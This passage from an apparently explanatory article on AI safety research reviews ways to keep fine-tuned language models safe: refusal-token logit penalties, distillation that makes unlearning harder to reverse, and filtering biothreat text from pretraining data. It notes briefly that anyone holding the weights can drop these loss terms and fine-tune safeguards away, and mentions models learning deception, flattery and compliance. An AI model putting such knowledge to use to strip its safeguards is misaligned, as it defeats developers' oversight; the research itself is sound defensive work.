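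It is less clear why this works. Keeping a word's logit fixed doesn't keep its probability fixed, because softmax also depends on the other logits. If a refusal starts with a logit of 6 and an unsafe opening with 2, the refusal has probability 0.98. Raising the unsafe logit to 8 reduces that to 0.12, but the penalty stays at zero because the refusal's logit hasn't changed. Bach and Tran also found that protecting randomly chosen words made the models safer. This suggests that at least some of the benefit comes from keeping the model close to its original state, rather than from protecting refusal words in particular.

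Neither the constrained loss nor the token penalty protects against someone who has the weights and wants to remove the safeguard. Both are terms in the fine-tuning loss, so that person can leave them out and use ordinary likelihood training. They are useful when the provider runs the training and customers supply only the data, or when the person fine-tuning the model wants to keep it safe.

### Building a model without the knowledge

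Another approach, which takes more compute, is to build a new model that never acquires the unwanted knowledge. In distillation, a new model with random weights learns to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one. If the existing model has learned to suppress a skill, the new model can copy its outputs without copying the weights that still support the skill. Counterfactual distillation, despite its name, continues training the existing model's weights.

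In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues trained small models to forget a language or an arithmetic skill, then distilled them into new models. The distilled models relearned the lost ability much more slowly than the unlearned models they had copied. To save computation, the researchers also tried adding noise to a copy of the unlearned model's weights and distilling the unlearned model into that noisy copy. More noise slowed relearning but required more training to restore the model's other abilities.

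Filtering the training data avoids the need for suppression. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data with text about biological threats removed. The models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text over 10,000 steps, a far stronger test than the ten or twenty-five examples used against deception.

Filtering works best for specialised facts that a developer can identify and leave out. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. Behaviours such as flattery or compliance are also harder to filter out, because a model can learn them from a few examples and they draw on abilities that developers want to keep.
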